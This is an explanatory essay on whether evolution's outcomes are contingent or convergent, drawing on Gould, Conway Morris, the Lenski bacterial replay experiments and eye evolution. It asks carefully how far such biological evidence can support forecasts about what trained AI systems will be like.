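# Evolutionary Inevitability, Contingency, and What Convergence Implies for AI

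## The dispute over replaying evolution, and why it is applied to AI

Biologists disagree about how much of what natural selection produced on Earth had to happen. Some think the large outcomes, including human intelligence, depended on accidents that could easily have gone differently. Others think selection would have found much the same solutions whatever the accidents. People who train AI systems also start a search without knowing what it will find, and some of them treat the history of life as evidence about how a strongly optimized AI will think, whether it will protect itself or pursue goals, and what it will value.

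In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to some point in the distant past, erasing everything that happened afterwards, and letting it run again. He called this thought experiment "replaying life's tape". If every rerun came out much like the original, then what happened was more or less inevitable. If the reruns took different directions, each sensible in its own terms, then nobody could call mammals, land animals or self-conscious minds inevitable.

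Gould expected the reruns to differ radically. His example was the animals of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed about 530 million years old that, in his interpretation, held far more basic body designs than exist today. If ten designs out of a hundred survive because of better anatomy, the same ten survive in every rerun. If they survive by luck, there are more than 17 trillion possible sets of ten, and each begins a different history. He thought that every step in evolution has a cause and that a historian could explain any rerun afterward, but that nobody could predict the outcome at the start, because a slight change early on alters everything that follows. He called this contingency, meaning that an outcome depends on earlier events that need not have happened. The philosopher John Beatty points out in *Replaying Life's Tape* that Gould wavered between rerunning from an identical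 past and rerunning from a slightly altered one. The radical contingency thesis is the strong claim, drawn from Gould's book, that most large evolutionary outcomes would be absent from most alternative histories.

Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist, drew the opposite conclusion, that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited" (quoted in American Scientist's *Replaying Evolution*, 2017). Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argued that living things have "surprisingly few choices". He told the University of Cambridge, when it announced a later book of his, that this is because only a minute fraction of the more than astronomical number of conceivable organisms would work. Lineages that start from different places therefore keep arriving at the same few designs. According to Nautilus' *If the world began again would life as we know it exist*, he also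 thinks that dolphins or crows might have filled the gap if our ape ancestors had not evolved big brains. His view is the robust replicability thesis, which holds that large evolutionary outcomes recur across very different starting conditions.

The two men disagreed less than their slogans suggest. Both accepted, as Nautilus notes, that accidents matter and that evolution sometimes repeats itself, but they disagreed about how much each matters. The answer may also depend on the level and timescale being studied. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, argues that single mutations can be unpredictable while a certain predictability emerges at higher levels and over longer times. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, a study of fishes in extreme habitats, frames the question as whether biologists can predict the circumstances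 under which evolution repeats. Anyone who wants to apply the dispute to AI needs an answer to that question, because AI training is a new set of circumstances.

### How evolution searches

An organism passes copies of its genes to its offspring, and the copying occasionally introduces errors, called mutations. Mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful. Under natural selection, variants whose carriers leave more offspring become more common over the generations. Nothing in this process favours a mutation for what it might make possible later.

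Chance also affects populations through genetic drift, the random fluctuation of gene frequencies from one generation to the next, which is strongest in small populations. Drift can eliminate even a helpful mutation. By a standard approximation, a new mutation that gives its carriers 1 per cent more offspring has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading through a large population, because at first very few individuals carry it and they may die for unrelated reasons. According to American Scientist, one mutation can also change the effect of the next, so the order in which they happen to arise can open some evolutionary paths and close others. Those who expect reruns of evolution to produce similar results emphasize selection, while those who expect different results emphasize mutation, drift and the order of mutations.

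*Mechanisms of Evolution*, from the University of Minnesota, explains that species descend from common ancestors, so a resemblance between two species has two possible explanations. The first is homology, similarity inherited from a common ancestor. NCSE's *What is Homology?* gives the example of a bat's wing and a human hand, whose bones have the same arrangement because bats and humans share an ancestor that had such a limb. The second is convergence, the independent origin of similar traits in separate lineages. Octopuses and humans both have camera eyes, but their last common ancestor, which the University of Cambridge dates to 550 million years ago and describes as possibly slug-like, had no eye that complex.

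The same organ can be both homologous and convergent. Birds, bats and the extinct pterosaurs all evolved wings from forelimbs. These limbs are homologous as forelimbs but convergent as wings, and LibreTexts' *Signs of evolution* stresses that the wings are built in distinctly different ways. A bat's wing is skin stretched across several long fingers, most of a pterosaur's wing hung from one enormous finger, and a bird's wing relies on feathers. Whether something evolved independently therefore depends on which feature is meant.

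### How training searches

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model has many billions of them. Developers choose the shape of the formula, called the architecture, and usually start the parameters at random values. They also choose an objective, which is a rule for scoring what the network does. A language model's first objective is usually to predict the next fragment of a text, and a number called the loss measures how wrong the predictions are.

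Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Calculus gives, for each parameter, the direction in which a slight change would reduce the loss, and the algorithm moves every parameter a little way in that direction:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of slopes (one per parameter) and η for the step size. A toy network might have a single parameter w and a loss of (w − 3)². At w = 0 the slope is −6, so with η = 0.1 the parameter moves to 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, and the next step takes w to 1.08. Further steps bring w closer to 3, where the loss is zero. In a real network, nobody knows beforehand which parameter values the descent will settle on.

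Reinforcement learning suits tasks where nobody can supply the right answer in advance but a person or a program can score an attempt. The system acts and receives a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make actions that earned more reward more likely. Developers commonly train a language model on text first, then apply reinforcement learning, for instance by rewarding code that passes its tests.

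People compare gradient descent with evolution because both are simple procedures that keep whatever scores better, and both produce complicated machinery that nobody designed piece by piece. But mutations arise in all directions, whereas a gradient gives a direction that reduces the loss. Evolution also works on populations of organisms, while gradient descent typically works on one network. Developers write the training objective, but no one chose reproductive success. A language model also learns from text written by an evolved species, and nothing comparable was involved in the origin of the eye.

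### The inference from evolution to AI

One route from the biology to AI runs through cost. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, a paper of 2021, considers how much computing it would take to evolve intelligence artificially, and concedes that an estimate of computing time leaves open whether human-like intelligence was a lucky result in the first place. If it was, a rerun inside a computer might never produce it. So the paper has to weigh Gould against Conway Morris. Similar reasoning can cover networks that nobody evolves at all, only trains. Written out in full, it has four premises:

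1. The feature arose several times independently.
2. It recurred because of the problem being solved, and not because of inherited starting material.
3. Training an AI poses the same problem.
4. The training search can reach the same solution.

Therefore strongly optimized AI, meaning AI that training has pushed far towards a high score, will have the feature.

The biological record bears directly on only the first two premises, and the second is harder to establish than a long list of examples suggests. *Approaches to Macroevolution* observes that convergence comes partly from the limited ways related lineages can develop. If five lineages inherit the same body plan and the same few ways to modify it, they may all respond to a challenge by evolving the same feature because they have few alternatives. A neural network inherits none of those restrictions, so this kind of repetition gives no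 reason to expect the feature in AI.

The third premise is often left unstated, but *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) is unusually open about it. The paper argues that if we want AI to converge on the cognitive abilities found in nature, we need to subject artificial agents to the problems that life faces in nature. This is advice to people building AI, and it gives no reason to think that a system trained on something else, such as predicting web text, will converge on anything an animal has. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) offers a weaker version. It grants that AI systems face different "pressures" from organisms, but suggests, calling the idea speculative, that only a restricted range of solutions would succeed for systems exposed to the same natural statistics, such as the distribution of visual scenes. This could support a forecast about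 how a vision system represents edges and objects, but not one about fear of death, because a distribution of scenes does not pose the problem of staying alive.

One argument for the fourth premise relies on past rediscoveries. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) claims that biological and artificial systems have arrived at similar internal representations, and argues that engineered systems would not reliably rediscover a mere biological accident. The argument has some force where evolution and AI development are independent, but often they aren't. People design the networks and produce much of the data, so a network can copy an accident of human history rather than rediscover it. Past rediscoveries are also of limited use for forecasting. We don't need to infer a feature that a trained system already has, because we can observe it, and the fourth premise is still an assumption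 about any feature that no system has yet.

*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) lists 14 architectural traits that different research groups invented at least three times each. One is attention, a mechanism by which a network weighs some parts of its input more heavily than others. The paper estimates that the rate of convergence per lineage in AI is about 50,000 times the rate in biology. Most of that difference must come from the number of lineages it divides by, which is about 20 major research groups for AI and millions of species for biology. The groups also read one another's work, so their inventions may not be independent. More importantly, human engineers invented these traits, so their recurrence is some evidence of how engineers search, but very little evidence of what gradient descent finds once the architecture is in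 place.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the fourth premise is about what "can" happen and the conclusion is about what "will" happen. A search that can reach one solution may find a different one that scores just as well. The argument is incomplete without some reason to think that training favours this solution over its rivals.

### The inference from contingency

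The opposing inference starts from the same record. Because a feature depended on the accidents of one history and training is a different history, some conclude that we can predict nothing about whether AI will have that feature. Others conclude that AI minds will be alien, unlike anything that evolved, which is itself a rather bold prediction. Gould's thesis gives this second conclusion little support. If outcomes are sensitive to details, then what an AI turns out to be like depends on the details of its training, many of which developers choose. A feature that arose only once in nature can still appear in a network if the training data contain it or if someone rewards it.

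Maps of possible minds also leave the matter open. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) arrange cells, brains, artificial agents and human–AI combinations by how they sense, process and act on information, and find clusters of existing systems with large empty regions between them. A region might be empty because evolution never happened to reach it, in which case AI could, or because nothing in it would work. We can't tell which from the map alone, though Solé and colleagues are hopeful that hybrids of humans and machines will reach forms that biological evolution did not produce.

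### Wings and aircraft

Flight shows what both inferences leave out. *Bringing Homologies Into Focus* (2008) notes that textbooks use the wings of butterflies, birds and bats as their classic illustration of similarity without a shared ancestral wing. Counting pterosaurs, powered flight arose four times. Someone in 1850 who knew this could have predicted that flying machines would have wings, because all four groups have them and the machines would have to deal with the same air. That would have been correct for aeroplanes, although balloons, which had been carrying passengers since 1783, stay up without wings. But all four groups also flap their wings, so the same person would have had equally good evidence for predicting that aeroplanes would flap, which they don't.

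The two predictions differ because of a fact about engineering that no number of further fossils would have revealed. Muscles pull and relax, and no animal has a limb that spins freely on an axle, so an animal's wing has to provide both lift and thrust. Engineers had engines and propellers, so they could hold the wing still and produce thrust separately.

A forecaster in 1850 who emphasized contingency would have done no better. Feathers and long bat fingers came from particular ancestries that engineers don't share, so this forecaster would have expected flying machines to be unpredictable, or to resemble nothing alive. Aircraft do lack feathers, but they have wings, because a broad surface that turns air downwards produces lift whatever it is made of. To predict which features would carry over, either forecaster needed to know what flight requires, what engineers could build, and what they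 were likely to try.

The early designers had also watched birds, so an aeroplane's wing is partly a copy and is weaker evidence for convergence than it would be if they had never seen anything fly. Language models raise the same difficulty because they learn from human writing.

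## What contingency means, and what replay experiments have found

Gould never formally defined contingency, and he used the word in two senses. An experiment can be evidence against one but not the other, so it matters which one a biologist has tested.

### Two senses of contingency

Evolution is contingent in what Beatty calls the unpredictability sense if identical ancestors in identical environments can have quite different descendants. It is contingent in the causal-dependence sense if the outcome depends on the starting point, so that different ancestors have different descendants even in the same environment.

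Beatty uses a marble at the bottom of a bowl as an example of something that lacks causal dependence. The marble could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, and its position doesn't show where it started. Gould denied that natural selection works like that. Whales, like fish, have no legs, as one would expect of swimming animals. But whales descend from four-legged animals and still have a rudimentary pelvis, which selection has not completely removed.

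Identical populations can diverge because of interactions between mutations, which biologists call epistasis. Suppose that two mutations, P and Q, each help a bacterium on their own but harm it in combination. Whichever spreads first will keep the other out. Some populations will end up with P and others with Q, although they all began with the same genes and selection favoured the fitter variant at every step. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that without epistasis for fitness, later mutations would not depend on earlier ones and there would be no meaningful contingency.

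Beatty also combines the two senses, so that an outcome is contingent if earlier states were necessary for it, or nearly so, but did not guarantee it. Wong, in *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability*, objects that causal dependence alone is compatible with inevitability. If an outcome required some earlier event, but that event was certain to happen, then the outcome depended on history and was still inevitable.

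*Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion*, a 2024 study of bacteria, reports both extreme parallelism and frequent historical contingency. These findings are compatible because the paper uses "contingency" to mean that a mutation's benefit depends on earlier mutations. If every population acquires the earlier mutation, every population can then acquire the later one.

### Path dependence

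In *Historicity in biology*, Cyr Desjardins (2009) argues that a process is historical when it can end in different ways and its past affects which one occurs. Ereshefsky (2014), in *Species, Historicity, and Path Dependency*, summarizes a distinction from Desjardins's later work between processes in which only the initial conditions matter much and path-dependent processes, in which the events along the way and their order also change the odds. A person's chance of dying from radiation after the Chernobyl disaster, for example, depends largely on the dose received there. In a path-dependent process, the final state can depend on whether event P or event Q came first.

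On this account, Gould's two ideas describe one property. A path-dependent system is sensitive to differences at the start and to differences that arise later, so its outcomes can diverge whether the starting conditions are different or the same. This sensitivity also varies over time. An event may rule an outcome out for good or make it unavoidable, so the same outcome can be contingent at one time and inevitable later.

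### Contingency as a frequency

Almost everything is contingent in a weak sense. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, call an outcome merely contingent if it depends on an event that might not have happened, even if that event was very likely. For instance, life on Earth depends on nucleic acids, but these are probably common in the universe. An outcome is radically contingent if it depends on events that would not happen in the vast majority of alternative histories. They therefore read the radical contingency thesis as a claim about how often outcomes occur across all possible evolutionary histories.

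A small chance for each lineage does not make an outcome rare across histories, because each history contains many lineages. If n lineages each have an independent probability p of evolving some trait, the probability that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a trait has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each lineage. With a thousand lineages, it appears in about 0.1 per cent of histories. With five million, it appears in more than 99 per cent. For Powell and Mariscal, a key question is whether a single history of life contains enough such chances to make an improbable outcome probable.

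An outcome can be radically contingent and still predictable, although Beatty calls this kind of contingency "unpredictability". Powell and Mariscal imagine an observer in the late Cretaceous who could foresee the asteroid impact, the extinction of the dinosaurs and the spread of mammals. The spread of mammals would still be radically contingent if few alternative histories contained such an impact. McConwell and Currie, in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency*, likewise warn against taking "unpredictability" to mean human ignorance. An outcome may have an ordinary causal explanation even if it cannot be predicted from facts about natural selection alone, such as the environment and the mix of traits in a population.

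Radical contingency doesn't require indeterminism either. If determinism is true, rewinding the world to exactly the same state gives exactly the same history, and Gould's experiment is trivial. But a claim about frequency covers all the histories that the laws of nature allow, and an outcome can be rare among those whether or not determinism is true. Laboratory replays are also compatible with determinism, because experimenters match the genes and the food but not the position of every molecule, and the remaining differences can produce different mutations. Beatty has since become more sympathetic to real chance, because he thinks that replaying from a slightly altered past leaves the origin of the alteration unexplained.

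A frequency requires a starting point. If eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, were a fluke, complex animals might evolve in most histories that already contain eukaryotes but in almost none that begin with the first cells. A frequency also depends on how the outcome is described. Powered flight arose repeatedly, but the pterosaur's kind of wing arose only once. So no one can test the claim that intelligence was inevitable, or the corresponding claim about AI, until someone says where the reruns begin and what would count as intelligence.

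### Twelve populations of bacteria

Richard Lenski, a microbiologist at Michigan State University, has been running a small-scale version of the experiment that Gould thought nobody could perform since 1988. He founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone and put them in identical flasks containing a little glucose. Every day his group moves one hundredth of each population to fresh medium, where the bacteria double between six and seven times before the next transfer. The group freezes a sample every 500 generations and can revive the bacteria later.

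Biologists call this design a parallel replay, because identical populations evolve side by side under the same conditions. It tests the unpredictability sense of contingency. Blount, Lenski and Losos, in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, a review of 2018, describe the results after more than 65,000 generations. How repeatable they look depends on what one compares:

| What one compares | Result across the 12 populations |
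|---|---|
| Fitness in the glucose medium | Much higher in all, and very similar in most |
| Growth and cell size | Faster growth and larger cells in all |
| Genes with beneficial mutations | Many of the same genes, in some or all populations |
| Exact changes to the DNA | Rarely the same |
| Mutation rate | Much higher in half of them |
| Fitness on other foods | Varies considerably |
| Growth on citrate in the presence of oxygen | One population only |

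The last row shows the most famous result. The medium has always contained citrate, added as a chemical aid, which the bacteria could in principle eat. *E. coli* normally can't grow on citrate when oxygen is present, and microbiologists have partly defined the species by that inability. After more than 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability. It is highly beneficial in these flasks, and the population eventually grew several times larger. None of the other 11 populations had evolved it by the time of the review.

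One success among 12 has two possible explanations. Citrate use may require a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time. Or it may require several mutations, and only this population happened to have the earlier ones. In that case, the earlier mutations were potentiating, meaning they made the trait possible or more likely without producing it. They must have spread by drift or for other reasons, because selection could not favor citrate use when nothing was using citrate yet.

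Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported a test of this in 2008. They revived clones from 16 points in the population's frozen history and let them evolve again, thousands of times in all. The trait reappeared only in populations founded by clones from generation 20,000 or later. If a single rare mutation were enough, early clones should have been as likely to produce citrate users as late ones, so the result suggests that some potentiating mutation had arisen by then. This is much stronger evidence for contingency than the original count of one population in 12, because it identifies a stretch of history that made the trait more likely to evolve.

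Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, investigated why citrate use took so long to evolve. Blount and colleagues use this and related work to reconstruct what happened. Citrate use would have been slightly beneficial in the original ancestor, but mutations that improved growth on glucose helped far more, and any rare citrate users could not compete with the bacteria that carried them. Adaptation to glucose then produced a genetic background in which citrate use was harmful. Between about 10,000 and 29,000 generations, further mutations, some of which seem to have helped the bacteria grow on acetate, a by-product of glucose metabolism, made citrate use slightly beneficial again. By that time strongly beneficial mutations were no longer sweeping through the population, so the first citrate users, which grew poorly on citrate, could last long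 enough to improve.

Even then they nearly disappeared. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* reports that they fell from 20 per cent of the population at generation 32,500 to 1 per cent by generation 33,000. Blount's explanation is that other bacteria had meanwhile become much better at using sugar.

### How rare is citrate use?

In 2016 Van Hofwegen and colleagues quickly obtained citrate-using *E. coli* by selecting for the trait directly. This looks like a serious objection, because the trait took 31,000 generations to appear in Lenski's experiment, and its rarity there may be a result of the experimental conditions and only weak evidence about evolution in general.

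Blount and colleagues in Lenski's group emphasize that isolating further citrate-using mutants required prolonged, intense and focused selection. They claim only that the earlier mutations were necessary under the conditions of the long-term experiment.

The objection refutes the idea that *E. coli* needs a uniquely lucky history before it can use citrate at all. But it does not undermine the 2008 replays, which compared early and late clones from the same population and found that the late ones evolved citrate use more often. The work on competition also suggests how both results could be right. In Lenski's flasks, a weak citrate user had to compete with bacteria that were rapidly improving on glucose, whereas direct selection for growth on citrate makes success on glucose matter much less. Growth on citrate is therefore much less contingent under direct selection than it was in Lenski's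 flasks. Because the contingency depends on the environment, the experiment does not prove that major innovations are flukes.

Other replays from frozen samples have found similar turning points. In another of the 12 populations, one lineage eventually displaced a second that had been fitter early on. Replays from early clones showed that the eventual winners were more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations, which the researchers traced to an interaction between mutations at two places in the genome. In a separate experiment, a virus that infects *E. coli* evolved a new way into the cell only if the bacteria had first acquired certain mutations. These cases show that small differences can decide an outcome, but Blount and colleagues count too few such experiments so far to show how often that happens.

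Parallel replays are more common, and most, like Lenski's, show broadly consistent responses. In one of the exceptions, researchers grew five identical populations of algae under raised carbon dioxide and saw two starkly different responses.

### Different histories, same environment

Testing causal dependence requires populations that already differ. In a historical-difference experiment, populations first evolve apart and then adapt to the same new environment. Michael Travisano and colleagues took a clone from each of Lenski's 12 populations after 2,000 generations, founded three new populations from each, and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations on maltose, a different sugar. The clones had differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, because nothing in their history had selected for it. By the end their descendants had nearly equal fitness, and in this respect the bacteria behaved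 much like Beatty's marble.

Several later experiments also found that fitness converged, though differences often remained in the genes. A study of 230 strains of yeast, bred from two very different parents, found that adaptation strongly tended to erase earlier differences. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* (2013) reports that history affected the viruses' genes but not their traits.

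However, selection does not always override the effects of history. Two closely related strains of a virus differed distinctly in their capacity for further adaptation, and *E. coli* from different animal hosts adapted to a glucose medium at different rates. In *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* (2023), both the genetic and the trait changes during adaptation to heat depended on the bacteria's genetic background. *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment* (Patton, Meraz and colleagues, 2025) reports that history restricted how far *E. coli* populations diversified, so contingency can reduce variety as well as produce it.

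Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies on 17 species. Evolution was less repeatable in traits than in fitness, and less repeatable still in genes. Repeatability also seems to fall as the populations' histories diverge, especially if the populations diverged in very different environments. Blount and colleagues chose the studies for their variety and did not formally combine the results statistically, so the survey shows trends but does not measure how quickly repeatability falls.

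### The aye-aye and the woodpecker

Populations in nature have often been diverging for millions of years, and they can then solve the same environmental problem in different ways. Woodpeckers hammer through wood with their beaks to reach the grubs inside, then pull them out with long, bristly tongues. The aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, eats the same kind of food but chisels through the wood with its teeth and extracts the grubs with a long, flexible finger. Each lineage modified the body parts it already had, since primates have no beaks and birds have no teeth or fingers they could use in this way.

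Whether this counts for or against Gould again depends on how we describe it. Two distantly related lineages independently evolved a way to find grubs, dig through dead wood and pull them out, which supports those who expect evolution to repeat itself. Blount and colleagues think that calling the two animals convergent misses the point, since their anatomical solutions are so different. That seems right about the anatomy. But someone who had studied only woodpeckers might have correctly predicted that another animal could live like this, even though they would have been wrong to predict a beak.

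Closely related species converge more often than distantly related ones. *Anolis* lizards on different Caribbean islands, for example, have evolved much the same set of body types. When close relatives converge, they are also more likely to have used the same gene. Shared inheritance probably explains part of this, but close relatives also tend to deal with their surroundings in similar ways, so they may face more similar problems.

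If the trend continues over greater distances, it weakens forecasts about AI that rest on similarities between animals, since a neural network shares no ancestor with any of them. No replay experiment has tested a gap nearly that large. The laboratory experiments also span decades and mostly use microbes, and Powell and Mariscal doubt how far the results generalize to the evolution of complex organisms over geological time. The available evidence on that scale comes from the fossil record and from living species in which similar traits evolved more than once.

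## When repeated evolution is evidence, and the case of birds and mammals

Conway Morris was one of the heroes of Gould's *Wonderful Life*, which relied heavily on his work describing some of the strangest animals of the Burgess Shale. He later turned against Gould's conclusions, for reasons that remain unclear according to *Walking the Line* (McConwell, 2019). His case against them rests on the many examples in *Life's Solution* (2003) of separate lineages arriving at the same result. The palaeontologist George McGhee made a more systematic collection in *Convergent Evolution* (2011), with a table of lineages for each trait. McGhee's explanation, as summarized in *On the Limits of Diversity* (Klimentidis, 2012), is that the planet has a finite number of ecological niches and many organisms exploit each one.

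Some examples of convergence are hard to dismiss. Dolphins descend from land mammals and the extinct ichthyosaurs from land reptiles, yet both evolved flippers and a streamlined body much like a shark's. Insects evolved a drum-like ear more than 20 times, on their bodies, wings and legs, and vertebrates evolved a similar ear through very different developmental processes. Camera eyes evolved in vertebrates, in octopuses and squid, in some jellyfish and even in a few single-celled organisms. McGhee expects the pattern to extend to other worlds, so that if anything large swims fast in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa, it will look much like a shark or a porpoise.

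Gould's defenders can also produce lists of things that evolved only once. In a 2018 lecture, Jonathan Losos, a biologist who studies lizards, asked people to stop making both kinds of list. McConwell reports that the audience then filled the question period with more proposed cases of convergence.

### Two reasons why evolution repeats itself

Different lineages may evolve similar traits because few solutions work, or because they inherited the same few ways to develop. Powell and Mariscal argue that Conway Morris and McGhee conflate these two explanations.

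On their account, repetition supports the robust replicability thesis only if the problem is widespread in the history of life, the possible solutions are few, and natural selection can reach them despite whatever the lineage has inherited. The number of times a trait has evolved doesn't by itself establish any of these conditions. Ant mimicry, for example, has evolved more than 70 times in insects and spiders, but it can't evolve on a planet without ants.

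Powell and Mariscal also think McGhee attacks a position Gould never held, that evolution doesn't repeat itself at all. Gould accepted that physical laws constrain the general form of organisms, and his emphasis on inherited development even predicts some repetition. One of his examples was a set of feeding limbs in crustaceans, which evolved from walking legs several times because each lineage had inherited the developmental pathways needed for the change.

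Powell and Mariscal call this kind of outcome a Gouldian repetition, because selection acts on inherited developmental machinery that is itself radically contingent. They call all other cases true convergence. In one well-understood Gouldian repetition, sticklebacks that colonized separate glacial lakes repeatedly lost much of their pelvic armour through changes that switched off the same inherited gene, *Pitx1*. If the history of life were rewound by a few thousand years, the armour would probably disappear again, but we would have no reason to expect this if it were rewound to a time before fish.

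Powell and Mariscal also criticise Gould. He accepted that laws shape the general form of organisms, but said that the details were far more interesting and that contingency explained them. Powell and Mariscal point out that he gave no argument for this ranking, and that he and Richard Lewontin had once mocked other biologists for doing the same thing when they acknowledged a rival explanation and then narrowed its scope until it no longer mattered.

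### Specificity, independence and scope

Powell and Mariscal propose judging each repetition by its specificity, its independence and its scope.

Specificity is how much the similar traits have in common. Blubber is more specific than insulation, since many different things insulate. Vague outcomes are more likely to recur, but this also makes them weak evidence against Gould, who would have readily predicted that large animals stay warm somehow. McGhee's prediction about Europa has this weakness. If he means only that fast swimmers will be streamlined, Gould would probably have agreed. If he means that they will resemble sharks or porpoises in other ways, the evidence is poor, because no animal outside the vertebrates does. Squid are spindle-shaped and have camera eyes, but otherwise look very little like a shark. Predictions about AI can have the same weakness. The prediction that a capable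 robot will represent its surroundings is almost certainly true, but we learn almost nothing from it about how the robot works.

Independence is the extent to which the lineages reached the trait without shared developmental machinery. Biologists usually call a trait convergent if the common ancestor lacked it, even if that ancestor already had most of the machinery for making it, so convergence does not guarantee independence.

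The *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean do not meet the requirement of independence. Their recurring body types include long-legged lizards in open habitats and short-legged ones on thin branches. Lizards on one island are generally more closely related to one another than to their lookalikes on other islands, so the body types must have evolved repeatedly. Both Beatty and Losos have treated this as evidence against Gould. Powell and Mariscal reply that although the sea separated the populations, they all started with nearly the same developmental process, which could explain why they produced the same few variants.

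Their objection shows that the islands are a badly designed test because they can't rule out shared development as the cause, but it doesn't establish that shared development is the cause. The islands are still a good test of a narrower claim about what anoles will do on another Caribbean island.

Scope is how common the necessary conditions are, and it is limited by the rarest one. More than 20 groups of flowers have evolved to attract beetles, but all of them needed beetles, which may well be a radically contingent product of life on Earth. Vessels for transporting water evolved far fewer times but are better evidence, because water behaves the same way everywhere. By these standards, Powell and Mariscal rank image-forming eyes among the strongest cases against Gould, though they don't consider them decisive.

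When biologists lack detailed knowledge of development, they can use how distantly related two lineages are as a rough guide to independence. One convergence between an insect and a mammal would then be stronger evidence than a dozen among closely related lizards. This works reasonably well, although even insects and mammals share some developmental machinery inherited from a common ancestor.

### Counting independent origins

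A calculation shows how much a shared inheritance can matter. Suppose a trait is either easy to evolve, so that half the lineages that face the relevant problem evolve it, or hard, so that only one in twenty does. Someone who is fairly sure that it is hard might start with odds of 1 to 100 that it is easy. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for updating them:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if easy ÷ probability of the evidence if hard)

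If one lineage faces the problem and evolves the trait, the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.05, which is 10. If three lineages do so independently, the ratios multiply:

10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000

The odds that the trait is easy rise from 1:100 to 10:1, a probability of about 91 per cent.

Suppose that the trait can't evolve without some precursor, and that all three lineages inherited the precursor from one ancestor. Their success is still strong evidence that the trait evolves easily in a lineage that has the precursor. But a rerun that starts earlier has to produce the precursor as well, and the precursor arose only once. With the same numbers, a single origin raises the odds that the precursor evolves easily from 1:100 to 1:10, a probability of about 9 per cent. Finding the trait in a fourth or fifth descendant would not raise this figure, because they all inherited the precursor from the same ancestor.

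Even 9 per cent is too high if we chose this ancestor because it had the precursor. This bias is worst for anything observers need in order to exist, where it is called an observation selection effect.

According to Smithsonian magazine's *Were Dinosaurs Meant to Fly?*, Conway Morris claimed that "birds" evolved at least three times, in the lineages of *Archaeopteryx*, *Microraptor* and *Rahonavis*, and concluded that they were preordained. All three were small dinosaurs whose ancestors already had feathers. It isn't certain that all of them could fly, but even if they could, this would mainly show that small feathered dinosaurs evolve flight rather easily. It would be very little evidence about whether feathers, or dinosaurs, would appear again if evolution were rerun. The same caution applies to AI systems that different companies train on much the same text, since a habit they all picked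 up from the text did not arise separately in each.

The calculation so far also leaves out failures. If 30 lineages faced the problem and only three solved it, the evidence favours "hard" by about 34,000 to 1. Powell and Mariscal consider a real example, in which about 70 lineages with simple eyespots never evolved an eye with a distinct lens. They reply that radical contingency concerns whole histories, in which a trait that is hard for each lineage to evolve can still be likely to evolve somewhere.

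Their reply seems right as a defence of replicability, but it limits what we can infer about a particular AI system. The chance that a feature evolves at least once in a whole history can help us estimate whether any of a thousand systems will have it, but to predict whether the next system will, we need the chance for a single lineage, which could be far lower.

### Eyes and the *Pax6* gene

In 1977 Luitfried von Salvini-Plawen and Ernst Mayr estimated that light-sensing cells had evolved more or less from scratch between 40 and 65 times. If that were right, eyes would be strong evidence for inevitability. *The new biology* describes the estimate as typical of a period, then about to end, when biologists stressed selection over history.

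In the 1990s geneticists discovered that damage to versions of the same gene, called *Pax6* in vertebrates and *eyeless* in flies, causes similar eye defects in flies, mice and humans. A fly's compound eye looks nothing like a mouse's, because it consists of hundreds of small units, each with its own lens. But *Primer and interviews* recounts that when researchers activated the mouse gene in parts of a fly larva where the fly's version is normally silent, the fly grew extra fly eye units in the wrong places. The mouse gene had switched on eye development, and the fly's own machinery had determined what kind of eye formed.

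Insect and vertebrate eyes may have evolved separately even though both use *Pax6*, so the shared gene does not show that all animal eyes are homologous or that the 40 to 65 origins were really one. *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* notes that *Pax6* is older than the eyes of either lineage and argues that each recruited it separately. *Gene expression mapping of the neuroectoderm across phyla* adds that the two kinds of eye begin in different places in the embryo, which also suggests separate origins from ancestral light-sensing cells.

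Biologists call this deep homology, the reuse of inherited genetic or developmental machinery in traits that arose separately. In *Deep homology and the origins of evolutionary novelty* (2009), Neil Shubin, Cliff Tabin and Sean Carroll traced animal eyes, the limbs of four-legged animals and the horns of beetles to modifications of genetic circuits that early animals already had. They suspected that flies and vertebrates had inherited a common network for growing appendages. Later work, which the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Cuttlefish Arms Are Not So Different From Yours* describes, extended the idea to cuttlefish, whose arms are anatomically very different from ours.

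Whether deep homology undermines a case of convergence depends on what the shared genetic machinery does. Structures can share a gene without being alike. The gene *Distal-less*, for example, helps form the limbs of four-legged animals, the tube feet of starfish and their relatives, and the coloured eyespots on butterfly wings. Powell and Mariscal argue that *Pax6* doesn't undermine the independence of eyes, because it doesn't determine how an eye's cornea, lens and retina are arranged. Different lineages even use different proteins to make their lenses transparent. The common ancestor of insects and vertebrates probably had light-sensing cells and *Pax6*, but no complex eye.

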